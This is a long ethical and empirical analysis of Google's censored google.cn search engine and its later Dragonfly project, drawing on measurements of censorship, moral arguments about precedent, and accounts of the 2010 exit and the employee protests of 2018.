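Glover is particularly interested in a side effect he calls a spiral, in which each person's behaviour makes others more likely to behave the same way, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. Human Rights Watch feared something similar in China, which is why it called its report *Race to the Bottom*. Companies that gave in to pressure would match whichever of them censored most heavily and handed over the most user data. Other governments were also watching, and would be harder to refuse if Google, Yahoo and Microsoft had already agreed to Beijing's demands.

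The Committee to Protect Journalists' *CPJ urges Internet companies to put principles before profits in China* (2006) describes the same fear, that China's approach, with American companies helping, would become a model for other repressive governments. In written testimony to Congress, the committee reported internet censorship in 22 countries over the previous year and at least 18 internet writers in Chinese prisons.

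None of this was a general demand that companies leave China. The Committee to Protect Journalists wanted them to use their superior technology and market dominance to resist Chinese pressure, with legislation to follow if that pressure proved too strong. It overestimated Google, which was losing the Chinese market to Baidu. Human Rights Watch thought none of the companies had a lasting technical advantage over their Chinese competitors. It rejected the choice between carrying on as before and leaving, and asked companies to decide carefully which services to offer and to stop censoring anything on their own initiative. It also said companies should have to prove they were doing better than their Chinese competitors. It wanted a law and a code of conduct that would bind all the companies, along with lobbying against the censorship rules, to make it harder to retaliate against any one firm.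 In his earlier chapter on Google in China, Spinello expected legislation to be reactive and ineffectual, and hoped instead that companies would regulate themselves.

Microsoft's experience suggests that a company could limit its censorship somewhat without leaving China. After the outcry over Zhao's blog, Microsoft said it would remove blogs only if they broke its terms of use or it received a legally binding notice, and that a removal under local law would apply only in the country concerned. From March to July 2006, Nina Wu used a Microsoft blog to write about the detention of her brother, the filmmaker Wu Hao, and the blog stayed up. Other bloggers still reported deletions. A search engine probably had less freedom to limit its censorship, because the authorities expected it to filter continuously without being told what to remove.

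The philosopher Ronald Green developed a fuller account of precedent in *When is "Everyone's Doing It" A Moral Justification?* (1991). He asked when the prevalence of a bad practice justifies joining in, so that the person who joins deserves no blame at all, and proposed five conditions. They concern whether refusing would unavoidably harm oneself or one's dependants, how much harm the practice does, whether joining in would encourage others to do the same, whether refusing would discourage them, and whether refusing would bring something even worse on other people.

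google.cn does poorly on the first of these, since Google stood to lose a market rather than its existence. Its refusal would hardly have discouraged Baidu, though it might have given Microsoft pause. Its best hope is the last condition, which is close to "better us than them". Green calls this one the "Judenrat condition", after the Jewish councils in German-occupied Europe. Council members often argued that they had to cooperate because the Germans would otherwise take control and make Jews suffer even more. Green accepts the logic of the argument but observes that events usually, and tragically, proved its factual claims wrong. Google faced nothing remotely like what the councils faced. But if people with so much reason to get the prediction right could be so badly mistaken, a company that also hopes to profit should be wary of its own forecasts.

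Green does not treat the last condition as sufficient by itself, and he uses Jim's case to explain why. Anyone who kills one person to save twenty also shows other murderers that threats of this kind will get people to kill for them. Green thinks Williams appealed to integrity because he overlooked this. The same reasoning applies to a government that wants companies to do its censoring. If Google accepts filtering as a condition of entry, officials in China and elsewhere learn that they can impose it.

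Richard De George's reply, *Green and Everybody's Doing It* (1991), begins by recalling that parents do not accept "everybody's doing it" as an excuse from children. De George adds that Abraham asked God to spare Sodom if it held ten just men, and did not argue that people were just because they did what everyone else was doing. That is a good answer to a company whose only defense is that Baidu censors too. It is weaker against Google's claim that users would be worse off if it stayed out of China, because that claim does not depend on how common censorship is.

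Williams himself doubted the argument from precedent. If an act is the best thing to do, anyone who copies it in the same position also does the best thing. The example can do harm only when people copy it without noticing that their position is different. He allows that people do make such mistakes, but George is too obscure for anyone to copy. Google was prominent enough to be copied, and another company could easily make this mistake by citing google.cn as proof that respectable firms censor in China, while leaving out the notice and keeping its users' email on Chinese servers.

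The existence of a worse rival weakens the argument from precedent less than it weakens the other arguments for refusing. Google's compliance with Chinese law showed officials in Tehran or Tunis what an American company would agree to, which Baidu's compliance could not. The evidence for this argument is weak, because campaigners in 2006 were predicting the effect of Google's example on other governments, and Iran and Tunisia were already censoring the internet without it. If the prediction was right, however, some of the harm from google.cn fell on people outside China, who gained nothing from its being better than Baidu.

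## What Chinese users gained from google.cn and lost when it closed

The case for google.cn inside China depended on it being better than Baidu. Researchers tested this several times while the service was running and generally found that google.cn hid less. On political subjects, however, its results were much closer to those of the Chinese services than to those of Google's unfiltered site. Whether google.cn helped a user therefore depended on which search engine they would otherwise have used.

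### How google.cn compared with its rivals

Between May and August 2006, Human Rights Watch compared google.cn with Baidu, Yahoo China and a trial version of Microsoft's MSN search. It tested them from both the United States and China to separate what each company removed from what the Firewall blocked. The testers first entered the addresses of twenty-five websites. Most were politically sensitive, such as those of the International Campaign for Tibet and BBC News, but a few were sites the government did not object to, such as Harvard University's.

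google.cn returned seventeen of the sites, MSN fifteen and Yahoo China eight. For five more, MSN left out the front page but listed some inner pages. Baidu answered every address with a link and left the blocking to the Firewall, so it is hard to place on this scale, but Human Rights Watch ranked it below google.cn.

The testers then searched for twenty sensitive terms and five harmless ones. google.cn displayed its removal notice for twenty-two of them, all except "Microsoft", "Paris" and the Chinese city of Dalian. The other two harmless terms were the names of Chinese celebrities, so a notice did not mean that the subject was political. Some critical results remained even when the notice appeared. The top result for the detained filmmaker Wu Hao was his sister's blog about his case, while Yahoo China's first two pages were all about other people called Wu Hao. State media dominated google.cn's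 first two pages on "Tibet independence" and the Tiananmen massacre, but some results took an opposing view. Baidu heavily censored many of the same searches and displayed no notice.

In June 2006, Reporters Without Borders tried to measure the difference by searching for six terms, including "human rights", "Falungong" and the date of the 1989 massacre, and classifying the first ten results for each. Lovink (2006) forwarded its press release to a mailing list as *Yahoo! clear worst offender in censorship tests on search engines*. On average, 83 percent of google.cn's results were pro-Beijing, compared with 78 percent on MSN, 97 percent on Yahoo China and 28 percent on Google.com. The release gives no average for Baidu but describes it as about as strict as Yahoo China. A typical first page on google.cn would have included one or two independent sources, compared with about seven on Google.com.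 Six terms are too few to make the exact percentages reliable, but the gap between Google's two services is very wide.

Nart Villeneuve's 2008 study for Citizen Lab used sixty keywords to check which websites each search engine left out of its results. China in the News' *Report zur Selbstzensur von Suchmaschinen in China* (2008) quotes the main figures from the magazine Technology Review. On average, Google censored 15.2 percent of the sites tested, Microsoft 15.7 percent, Yahoo 20.8 percent and Baidu 26.4 percent. Villeneuve estimated that the foreign engines offered about 20 percent more content than domestic ones.

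The figures also show that the engines often censored different sites. At least one engine censored 313 of the sites at some point, but only 76 of these disappeared from all four engines at least once, and only eight were missing from all four in every test. This suggests an argument for google.cn that Google did not make, which is that someone who searches on two engines can find sites that either one alone would have hidden, even if both censor equally. But few people check a second search engine when they have no reason to think the first has left something out.

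Villeneuve's method could not distinguish a censored search from one that had no matches to begin with, a weakness Citizen Lab later acknowledged. The ranking also depended on the measure. Forbes reported that, by one of Villeneuve's counts, Microsoft censored the results of more searches than Baidu did. Microsoft also censored Chinese Wikipedia entries that Baidu still listed.

*An Analysis of Chinese Search Engine Filtering* (Zhu, Bronk and Wallach, 2011) compared how many matches google.cn and Google.com reported for 44,102 popular search terms from August 2009 to March 2010, google.cn's last months. The counts could differ tenfold for reasons other than censorship, but about 66 terms fell clearly outside that range, including 34 pornographic and 28 political terms. For Chai Ling, a leader of the 1989 protests, Google.com reported 230,000 matches and google.cn reported 34.

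In March 2010, a search for Falun Gong returned 880,000 results on Google.com and 16,900 on google.cn. The first hundred google.cn results came from fewer than twenty sites, all apparently under government control. Zhu and colleagues concluded that for the most sensitive searches, google.cn was probably showing only sites on an approved list, which is much stricter than removing blacklisted sites. Google may have been less strict in 2006, when Human Rights Watch could still find some sympathetic pages about Falun Gong's leader.

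### What a 2 percent rate can hide

Google's estimate that filtering would affect fewer than 2 percent of searches is not obviously wrong, but such figures depend heavily on what is counted. Zhu and colleagues found obvious filtering for only about one popular term in 670. But even a search for "hello" triggered google.cn's removal notice, because Google had dropped one result from the tenth page.

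A low overall filtering rate can coexist with a very high rate for political searches. Suppose that people make a million searches a day on google.cn, that filtering affects the full 2 percent, or 20,000, and that 10,000 of the million are about sensitive political subjects. *According to Local Laws and Corporate Policies*, a Dalhousie University thesis, offers a realistic rate for the political searches. It compared the top ten results from google.cn and Google's Canadian site in May 2008 for terms related to Falun Gong and Tibet, and found filtering in 81 percent of the searches. At that rate, filtering would affect 8,100 of the 10,000 political searches. The remaining 11,900 affected searches would be about 1.2 percent of the 990,000 searches on other subjects, such as train times.

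Those 10,000 searches could still have produced more useful results on google.cn than elsewhere. The Reporters Without Borders averages allow a rough comparison. Out of every 100 results for sensitive searches, 17 on google.cn and 72 on Google.com came from sites that were not pro-Beijing. For Baidu, the table uses an assumed figure of 5. The Google.com figure is too high for someone in China, where the Firewall blocked many of those pages and could cut off the search itself, so the table also includes a case in which half of those 72 results were useless.

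| What the user would otherwise have used | Independent results per hundred | Effect of using google.cn instead |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 5 | 12 more |
| Google.com, all results useful | 72 | 55 fewer |
| Google.com, half of them useful | 36 | 19 fewer |
| No search engine | 0 | 17 more |

google.cn's users presumably came from more than one of these rows. If they all came from either Baidu or Google.com, google.cn increased the average number of independent results only if more than 82 percent of them came from Baidu. On the less generous assumption about Google.com, the threshold drops to 61 percent. Making Baidu a little better, at 10 results instead of 5, raises the two thresholds to 89 and 73 percent. So for political searches, google.cn had to draw a clear majority of its users from Baidu, or keep them from moving there, before it did more good than harm.

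Market share figures, though they come from different sources, suggest that google.cn kept Google's share steady without taking much from Baidu. Zhu and colleagues cite 2009 shares of roughly 30 percent for Google, about the same as in 2005, and 69 percent for Baidu, up from 46 percent. Baidu seems to have grown by taking share from others, such as Yahoo China, which fell from more than 40 percent in 2003 to 0.3 percent in 2010.

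If Schrage was right to forecast that Google.com would lose nearly all its users, most people using google.cn in 2009 would otherwise have switched to Baidu. They probably found somewhat more about politics on google.cn than they would have on Baidu. If most would have stayed with Google.com despite its slowness, they probably found less than they would have there, though users who knew the difference could reduce the loss by going back to Google.com for sensitive searches. Schrage's forecast was plausible, but google.cn's launch made it impossible to test.

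For ordinary searches, google.cn seems to have been better than either google.com or Baidu. Google.com failed about one time in ten, so in the example, moving a million searches from google.com to google.cn would keep about 99,000 ordinary searches from failing. People who would otherwise have used Baidu probably got slightly better answers from google.cn. China Tech Story's *Baidu falling behind Google?* (2007) describes a blind test in which 2,769 people made 11,864 comparisons between the two engines' results. They preferred Google's 48.2 percent of the time and Baidu's 39.8 percent. Google won in seven of the eight subject areas, including science and education, and lost in entertainment.

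### The Western search engine that stayed

A comparison made in 2006 or 2008 can't show whether a foreign company would keep censoring less than Baidu. Microsoft's record is the best available evidence, because its search engine, now called Bing, stayed in China after Google left. In 2006 it was very close to google.cn, with fifteen sites to Google's seventeen in one test and slightly fewer pro-Beijing results in the other.

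Citizen Lab compared Bing with Baidu and another Chinese engine, Sogou, in 2022 and 2023. To distinguish censorship from a lack of matching pages, its researchers searched Bing for pages containing either a sensitive term or the word "microsoft". Such pages exist, so an empty list meant that Bing had blocked the search. They then limited the same search to microsoft.com, which Chinese censors were unlikely to have approved for sensitive subjects. If only this second search came back empty, Bing was restricting the term to approved sources. Citizen Lab calls this "soft" censorship, and users see what looks like an ordinary page of results.

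The researchers first tested the names of 18,863 notable people from Wikipedia. Bing, the American search engine, censored 189 of them, slightly fewer than Baidu, which censored 219, and Sogou, which censored 282.

But the number of rules or names is a poor measure of how much a filter catches. Baidu had 559 soft-censorship rules containing the character for Xi Jinping's surname, many of them aimed at particular puns and insults. Bing had one, which applied to every search containing the character and so also affected searches for the actress Xi Xue. The researchers therefore estimated how many web pages matched each rule, using Bing's Canadian service, which as far as they knew did not apply China's political censorship. By this measure, Bing censored slightly less than Baidu overall because Baidu was stricter about pornography, illicit goods and other crime, but Bing censored more on politics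 and religion.

Bing also had a shorter list of approved sources than Baidu usually did. When a search triggered its filter, Bing drew results from the same 92 sites, most of them state-approved news outlets. Baidu mainly used two lists, one of 70 sites and one of 301.

Citizen Lab applied these results to the argument that a North American company could offer a less restrictive service. It reasoned that even if good ends can justify censorship, the foreign service has to actually be less restrictive, and Bing was not on political subjects. The measure counts web pages rather than the searches people make, and the breakdown by subject relies on samples of 200 rules from each platform. The researchers also tested only the automatic filtering of searches, so they would have missed other ways of removing results. Bing's broad rules may reflect a company unwilling to spend much on precise ones,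 rather than one especially eager to please the government, but the effect on users is the same either way.

According to Hong (2014), in *New research claims that Microsoft's Bing censors heavily within China*, an earlier test by the monitoring group GreatFire also found that Bing censored more heavily than Baidu. GreatFire examined more than 30,000 searches in 2014 and counted 139 terms for which Bing displayed no results. Citizen Lab found no political terms that Bing blocked in this way. If both tests were accurate, Bing had replaced empty pages with results from official sources, a form of censorship that users are less likely to notice.

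Citizen Lab researchers found in 2022 that Microsoft's Bing applied some of its Chinese political censorship to the search suggestions it offered in North America. But Bing restricted its main search results only for users in mainland China, according to Citizen Lab's *A Comparison of Search Censorship in China*.

This doesn't prove that google.cn would have gone the same way, since Google might have resisted more than Microsoft did. It is more relevant to Dragonfly, which Google was building for a China where Bing already operated. In 2018 Google could no longer cite the 2006 comparisons as evidence that an American search engine would hide less than Baidu.

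### What Google's presence changed

Google had also hoped to improve the Chinese market by example, including through its notice that results had been removed. Yahoo China added a notice in July 2006, but it appeared at the bottom of every results page, so it didn't show which searches Yahoo had censored.

By 2010 Baidu had a notice too. In tests that began after google.cn closed, Zhu and colleagues found it above Baidu's results for 120 of their search terms, nearly all of them sensitive. It was easier to see than google.cn's, which had been at the bottom of the page. Google's main rival had therefore adopted a very similar practice within about four years. Google's example is a plausible reason, but so is public criticism of all the search companies, and the tests can't separate their effects.

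Whatever the cause, the improvement does not seem to have lasted. In 2023 Citizen Lab had to use its special searches on both Baidu and Bing because neither reliably told users when it was censoring their results.

The other change was the Global Network Initiative, which published its guidelines in October 2008. Bob Boorstin, Google's director of policy communications, told the Associated Press (2008) that so many companies and groups acting together were more likely to change government policies than any one company alone. This partly addresses the worry that each company would give in because the others had.

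But the initiative could do little in Chinese search. The Taipei Times (2010) named Google, Microsoft and Yahoo as founding companies. They could not bind Baidu, and Yahoo no longer controlled Yahoo China. Citizen Lab planned to check whether members were following their own principles, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Tech giants to be rated on human rights*. Citizen Lab's later findings about Bing are not encouraging, since Microsoft was a founding member. If google.cn helped bring the initiative about, it was probably more because criticism of it made the companies want common rules than because it set a good example.

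### What users lost when Google left

When Google closed google.cn in March 2010, it sent users to its Hong Kong site. Zhu and colleagues tested that site twenty-five times between May 2010 and February 2011 and found no sign of political filtering by Google. Users on the mainland still had to reach the site through the Firewall, as they had with Google.com.

For political information, closing google.cn largely reversed the exchange Google had made in 2006. Users got fuller lists of results but a less reliable service. Many put up with this, at least at first, and Google's market share fell only from about 30 percent in 2009 to 26 percent in 2010.

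Chinese users lost much more when China blocked Google itself. Reuters dates the block on the main search page to 2010, but Zheng and Wang, two researchers who studied its effects, describe earlier blocks as temporary and treat 2014 as the start of the lasting one. The date matters because anyone adding up the losses from Google's departure may be combining two events. Google first stopped censoring and moved its service abroad, and the Chinese government then cut people off from that service.

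Economists and management scholars have used these events as natural experiments, in which something outside the researchers' control affects one group but not a similar one. In *Shadow of the Great Firewall*, Zheng and Wang compared patents by inventors in China with matched patents from nearby regions, before and after the 2014 block. To use invented figures, if a measure of how widely inventors search for ideas fell by five points in China and two in the neighbouring regions, the estimated effect of the block would be the extra three points. Zheng and Wang found that after the block, inventors in China stayed closer to technologies and ideas they already knew. The effect was weaker for inventors with many collaborators, who could presumably ask colleagues instead, and stronger in fields close to basic science.

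In *Information Accessibility and Corporate Innovation*, Kong, Lin and colleagues (2022) found a large and lasting fall in the amount and quality of innovation at firms that relied on foreign knowledge after Google's search services in China ended. These firms also cited fewer foreign patents, as one would expect if they were finding fewer of them. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers reported stronger effects in regions with local web filters and at firms with few other sources of foreign information. This makes it more likely that the cause was lost access to information rather than a general slowdown.

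In *Panda Games*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2020) studied what companies told their investors after Google's 2010 withdrawal. Chinese firms' announcements about their foreign deals became more optimistic, both in absolute terms and relative to announcements about purely domestic deals. Firms with foreign operations also published more optimistic annual reports and managed their reported earnings more, and their share prices became less informative. Insiders could then sell more of their shares at higher prices. Investors in China had apparently used Google to check claims about business abroad, and executives took advantage when this became harder.

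These studies support Google's claim that its search engine was valuable to people in China, with evidence about behaviour rather than forecasts. Their common weakness is that another change at about the same time, such as wider blocking of foreign websites, could look like an effect of losing Google if it hurt Chinese firms with foreign ties more than other firms. People who kept using Google through proxies would bias the results the other way, by making the loss look smaller than it was for those who were cut off.

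It is also unclear how much of the benefit required a censored service. An engineer looking for a foreign patent needed Google to be fast and reliable, but it made no difference to her whether it hid pages about Tibet. The studies of innovation therefore show the value of the results google.cn provided, but they can't show whether that value outweighed the harm of its censorship. The study of the 2014 block doesn't measure the loss of google.cn, which had closed four years earlier. Its results count against the decision to stop censoring only if China would not have blocked a Google that kept censoring. That seems likely enough, given that Bing stayed, but it makes the loss a penalty that the government imposed for refusing to censor.

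None of these three studies measures what people in China knew about their own government before and after Google left. But the investors' case suggests that ordinary and political information are harder to separate than the worked example assumes. A search for a company's overseas contracts would not have counted as political, and google.cn would probably have answered it in full. Yet such searches helped people with little power catch powerful people lying, which is a large part of what political information is for.

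## What made Google stop in 2010 and again with Dragonfly

A company that relies on a "better us than them" argument has trouble knowing when to stop, because it is comparing itself with its rivals instead of with a fixed standard. In an invented example, a rival hides ten of every hundred relevant pages and Google hides five. The government then tightens its rules, and the rival hides thirty while Google hides twenty-five. Google's users are much worse off, but they still see five more pages than the rival's users, so the argument for staying is as strong as before. To know when to leave, Google would have had to track its lead over Baidu or set a limit in advance on its own censorship, however bad Baidu became. It announced no such test in 2006, but it still stopped in 2010 and again with Dragonfly.

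### Brin's doubts and Google's change of language

In June 2006, less than five months after google.cn opened, Sergey Brin told reporters that Google had thought it could compromise its principles, give Chinese users more information and "perhaps make more of a difference". He also called refusing to operate in China "perfectly reasonable", but said that was "not where we chose to go right now". Business Ethics Blog quoted the remarks from an Associated Press report.

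His doubts did not change the policy for more than three years. *Exploring Dialectical Tensions for Institutional Maintenance* (Baker and Tang, 2015) notes that shareholders, human rights activists, consumers and the Western media also criticised google.cn, but Google kept running it. The study compares the company's testimony to Congress in 2006, 2008 and 2010, and shows that Google first defended the service and then denounced the kind of censorship it had carried out.

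In 2006, Google presented free expression and business as conflicting goals, and said China was too important a market to stay out of. In 2008 it distinguished benign censorship, such as removing child pornography, from political censorship by authoritarian governments. Google said it helped with the first and resisted the second, although google.cn was removing political results at the time. By 2010 it was presenting free expression as good for business. It described censorship as a trade barrier that held back American companies, and asked the US government to make internet openness part of its trade and foreign policy.

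Baker and Tang conclude that Google still put business first, even when it sounded like a human rights organisation. They studied public statements, which can't show why executives made a decision. But Google was condemning political censorship well over a year before it stopped censoring google.cn, so its new language doesn't explain the exit.

### The attack on Gmail

Google's relations with the Chinese government worsened during 2009. In its March 2010 post, Google complained that over the previous year China had persistently blocked Facebook, Twitter and three of Google's own services (YouTube, Google Docs and Blogger).

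In mid-December 2009 Google detected a sophisticated attack on its corporate systems. The attackers, operating from China, stole some of its intellectual property and also targeted at least twenty other large companies. David Drummond, Google's chief legal officer, disclosed the attack in a blog post on 12 January 2010, saying Google had evidence that a main aim was to get into the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. The attackers seem to have reached only two accounts, where they saw subject lines and details such as the date an account was created, but not the contents of emails. Google also found that outsiders had been routinely reading the accounts of dozens of other people who campaigned for human rights in China, some of them in the United States and Europe. Those intruders had probably tricked users into giving up their passwords or infected their computers, without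 breaching Google.

Google had kept Gmail out of China so that the police could not order it to hand over messages. The attack suggested that someone was trying to steal what the police could not legally demand. Drummond did not accuse the Chinese government, but KUNC (2010), an American public radio station, later carried a report on a leaked US diplomatic cable in which a Chinese government source said the government had ordered the attack. The claim came from one source, which is not enough to prove it.

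Security alone is a poor explanation for Google's decision to close google.cn. Gmail ran on servers abroad, so attackers could keep trying to break into it whether or not Google had a search engine in China. If security had been its only concern, Google could have repaired its systems, as it did, and gone on filtering. The attack mattered more because Google was now removing pages at the request of a government that many people suspected of spying on Google's users.

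### An incomplete departure

Drummond wrote in his post that Google was no longer willing to censor google.cn and would spend the next few weeks asking the government whether it could legally run an unfiltered search engine in China. If not, it might have to close google.cn and perhaps its Chinese offices. He stressed that executives in the United States had made the decision without the knowledge of the staff in China, presumably to protect them from retaliation.

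The Chinese government told Google that self-censorship was "a non-negotiable legal requirement". On 22 March Google began redirecting google.cn visitors to its Hong Kong site, where it offered uncensored results in the simplified Chinese characters used on the mainland. It said it would keep its research staff and a sales team in China, and it published a daily updated page showing which of its services people there could reach.

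Officials also objected to the redirect. *Google scrambles to save Internet license in China* (McDonald and Liedtke, 2010) reported that Beijing was threatening to take away Google's internet licence, which was due for renewal on 30 June. In a statement quoted by the legal news service JURIST (2010), Drummond wrote that without the licence Google "would effectively go dark in China". Google therefore replaced the automatic redirect with a page on google.cn that took users to Hong Kong when they clicked anywhere on it. *Would Google.CN be a “Non-Search Engine” Site?* (donnie, 2010), a post on a Harvard blog, called this a "smart lawyering thing". The page also linked to services such as music and translation, which Google said it could provide locally without filtering. *Google gets Chinese license* (Weintraub, 2010) reported on 9 July that the government had renewed the licence.

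In 2010 Google stopped censoring its search results but kept a licence, offices and some services in China, so it gave up less and could return more easily. Karan Bhatia, a Google vice president, later told a Senate hearing that "we exited the country", according to the transcript from Senator Josh Hawley's office, but that overstates how far Google withdrew.

### Principle, security or a losing position

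Google may also have left because it was losing to Baidu. Baker and Tang put Google's share of the Chinese search market at about 25 percent, far behind Baidu's. Ben Heineman, in an essay published by Harvard's Belfer Center three days after the redirect began, observed that China brought in a small fraction of Google's revenue. Google's shares fell $2.50 to $557.50 on the day of the redirect, a drop of less than half of one percent.

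Google's weak position in China helps explain why it could afford to leave, but not why it chose January 2010. Its market share had been roughly the same since 2005. Google also had something to lose. Baidu's American shares had risen by about half since Google first threatened to leave, according to a report carried by China Digital Times, so investors evidently thought Google's users were valuable. Press estimates cited by Baker and Tang later put the advertising revenue Google gave up in the billions of dollars.

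There is some evidence that Google acted on principle, at least in Brin's case. He had lived in the Soviet Union until he was six. *Google China Censored Search Coverage* (Gallagher, 2018), the notes of the reporter who revealed Dragonfly, says that several people who had worked with Brin described his discomfort with the censorship as genuine, and that he had argued with colleagues about it. After the exit, Brin said he saw "earmarks of totalitarianism" in some Chinese policies. But his childhood alone doesn't explain the exit, since it hadn't kept Google from opening google.cn in 2006.

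Tan and Tan (2012), in *Business Under Threat, Technology Under Attack, Ethics Under Fire*, describe the conflict as "ostensibly" about censorship and place it among wider political and cultural conflicts. Heineman thought the danger to dissidents mattered as much as the worsening censorship. The most likely explanation is that the attack settled an argument Brin had been losing. Eric Schmidt had wanted to stay, but Google's small revenue in China made it easier to give way.

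In his announcement, Drummond quoted the 2006 promise to reconsider if Google could not achieve its objectives in China. He said those objectives were more access to information and a more open internet, but he gave no figures on either and did not say how many people google.cn had reached, how much it had filtered, or whether its users were better informed than Baidu's. Villeneuve's 2008 tests had found that google.cn censored fewer sites than Baidu, so on that comparison the original case for staying still held.

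Google instead cited the government's behaviour, including the attack, the surveillance and the new restrictions. These were reasonable grounds for leaving, and the restrictions suggested that China's internet was not opening up as Google had hoped. But the promise did not work as a test of when Google should leave. Someone reading it in 2006 could not have predicted that Google would leave after a hack of its email system, or that four years of political filtering would not be enough to make it leave. The promise only made leaving look consistent with what Google had said before.

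### Why Google tried again

In 2010 Google said it was no longer willing to censor google.cn, but it did not rule out censoring search results in China again. If conditions there had improved, a return would have been consistent with its reasons for leaving. By 2018, however, censorship and surveillance had become more pervasive, as The Intercept noted when it revealed Dragonfly.

But the market had grown to more than 750 million internet users. Brin and his co-founder Larry Page had stepped back from daily management, and Sundar Pichai, chief executive since October 2015, said publicly in June 2016 that Google wanted to be "in China serving Chinese users". According to Baker and Tang, the company had begun softening its tone within two years of the exit, when it hoped to promote its Android phone software and shopping search there. According to The China Project's *Leaked docs*, by the time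 of the leak Google had opened an artificial intelligence research centre in Beijing, released several apps and agreed to invest half a billion dollars in the Chinese retailer JD.com.

On 18 July 2018, Google's search chief, Ben Gomes, explained the purpose of Dragonfly to the people building it. The Intercept's *Leaked Transcript of Private Meeting Contradicts Google’s Official Story on China* (2018) prints his remarks. He said a huge share of the internet users Google was missing were in China, so anyone who took the company's mission seriously should focus on them. He also said China was ahead in some kinds of innovation and would "teach us things that we don't know". He hoped to launch in six to nine months and wanted the search engine ready in case relations between Washington and Beijing suddenly improved.

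Gomes did not mention censorship or claim that Google would hide less than Baidu, which had been the point of the argument in 2006. According to The Intercept's sources, the timing of the launch depended on government approval and on Google's confidence that its app would be better than Baidu's search service. The second condition was the closest thing to a stated measure in either episode, but it seems to have concerned the quality of the search results. A search engine could meet such a condition by answering everyday questions well while censoring politics at least as heavily as Baidu.

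### What the plan kept from google.cn

Most of what the public knows about Dragonfly comes from The Intercept, which relied on leaked documents and on current and former employees, nearly all of them anonymous. Google rarely answered its questions. The reports are detailed, and several sources confirmed one another's accounts, but the reports describe prototypes, which Google might have changed before launch.

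The blocklist included the Chinese for "human rights", "student protest" and "Nobel Prize". It also applied to image search, spelling corrections and suggested searches, so the app would not suggest banned subjects. The prototypes linked searches to the user's phone number, according to The Intercept, and a later report said the app would also track the user's location.

One source said that Google had built a system to replace its weather and air pollution data with figures from an unnamed provider in Beijing. The source feared that these figures would understate the pollution. If so, the app would have misled people about their health, the subject Pichai chose to show how much good a filtered Google could do.

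The notice was the only one of google.cn's safeguards that clearly survived in Dragonfly, which would have told users that "some results may have been removed due to statutory requirements". The unfiltered Google.com was no longer an alternative because China had already blocked it. Nothing in the reports suggests that Google meant to host Gmail in China, but search records would have been stored within reach of the authorities, in data centres probably in Beijing or Shanghai. That would have defeated the purpose of keeping email abroad, because a list of someone's searches, tied to a phone number, could identify a dissident about as easily as his emails could.

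Some of Google's own staff saw this early. In January 2017 the company assigned Yonatan Zunger, an engineer who had worked there for fourteen years, to review Dragonfly's effects on privacy. The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018) gives his account, which was supported by three other people who worked on the project. Scott Beaumont, who ran Google's business in China, wanted the review to be a formality. When he heard that the reviewers would check whether users controlled their own data and whether hackers could get at it, he replied, "I don't know if I want you asking those questions."

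Zunger's team concluded, in a report of more than a dozen pages, that the authorities would expect Google to work as part of their policing and surveillance system. In Europe or North America the company could fight a government demand in court, refuse to build surveillance tools, or tell people how it might use their data, but in China each of these would be difficult or impossible. Zunger planned to present the report to Pichai and other senior executives, but they held the meeting in late June 2017 without telling him. He had already decided to take another job, and said he would otherwise probably have resigned in protest.

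Google could have applied its 2006 safeguards to the new plan at this point. The people at the company whose job was to raise the problem did so more than a year before the leak, but Beaumont disregarded their objections and work on the project continued.

### How the leak stopped Dragonfly

Only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees knew about Dragonfly when The Intercept published its first report on 1 August 2018. Two days later, The Intercept (2018) reported that managers had responded by cutting off access to documents about the project. As many as 1,400 employees then signed a letter complaining that they lacked the information to make "ethically-informed decisions" about their own work, according to *Google Employees Outraged Over Its Chinese Search Engine Are Just Doing As They’re Told* (Meyer, 2018).

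At a staff meeting on 16 August, Pichai said the project had been "in an exploration stage for quite a while now" and promised to be open about it once there was a definite plan. The Intercept's *Google Executives Misled Staff in Meeting on China Censorship* (2018) reports that Brin said he had known nothing about it until the news broke. One person working on the project guessed that Brin had known very little, because Beaumont "went to great lengths to ensure that was the case". If so, Brin, the executive most likely to object, had little chance to do so. But he did not condemn the plan when he learned of it, and spoke only of "certain trade-offs".

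Jack Poulson was one of about five employees who resigned over Dragonfly. The Intercept (2018) reported that before a Senate hearing in September, he wrote to the committee about "a pattern of unethical and unaccountable decision making" at the top of the company. On 27 November, Google employees (2018) published an open letter backing Amnesty International's call to cancel the project. They objected to technologies that "aid the powerful in oppressing the vulnerable", wherever this happened. Hundreds eventually signed the letter under their own names.

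The letter, which Gizmodo reprinted, said that many of the signatories had joined Google partly because of "its previous position on Chinese censorship and surveillance". The 2010 exit had therefore made a return harder by attracting employees who took that position seriously. This is one of the side effects of refusing that Glover describes, and neither side in 2010 seems to have expected it.

It is harder to say how much the protests achieved by themselves. The 1,400 who signed in August were fewer than one employee in sixty, and Google could easily replace five who resigned. Earlier in 2018 Google had chosen not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after more than 4,000 employees objected, but Pichai denied that staff pressure had decided the matter. "We don't run the company by holding referendums," he said, in a remark that *Google CEO Sundar Pichai Finally Opens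 Up About That Censored Search Service* (Meyer, 2018) quotes in slightly longer form.

Google's privacy team did the most direct damage to Dragonfly. Google's rules called for privacy staff to review any use of people's searches, but the team learned only from the press that Dragonfly's engineers were using searches that people in China typed into 265.com, which passed them on to Baidu. The Intercept's *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation* (2018) says that the privacy team confronted the executives in charge, and that Google then barred the engineers from using the data.

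The engineers instead had to use Chinese-language searches from countries such as Malaysia and the United States. People there search for different things, so the engineers could no longer tune the results properly for users in China. Google moved several groups of them to projects for India, Brazil and other markets. One source said that losing the data had "stopped progress". The project therefore stalled because of a rule about handling search data, after objections to censorship had failed to stop it, and the rule took effect only because someone had told a reporter about the project.

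Dragonfly faced other obstacles besides the leak. Google still needed Beijing's approval, and managers had told the team that the trade war between the United States and China was the main thing holding it up. American politicians also pressed the company. Vice President Mike Pence called on Google to end the project immediately, and sixteen members of Congress wrote to Pichai. Dragonfly might have failed even without the leak, but Beaumont had told staff in July that, apart from the trade talks, Chinese officials agreed on letting Google back in. People close to him said he feared the leak had ruined the chance of an early launch.

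Pichai never announced a decision to stop. He told the House in December only that there were no plans to launch "right now", and acknowledged that more than a hundred engineers had worked on the project, according to Human Rights in China's *“No” to a Google Search Engine with Chinese Characteristics* (2018). The Intercept (2018) reported that he would not rule out launching a tool for censorship and surveillance in China when a congressman asked him to.

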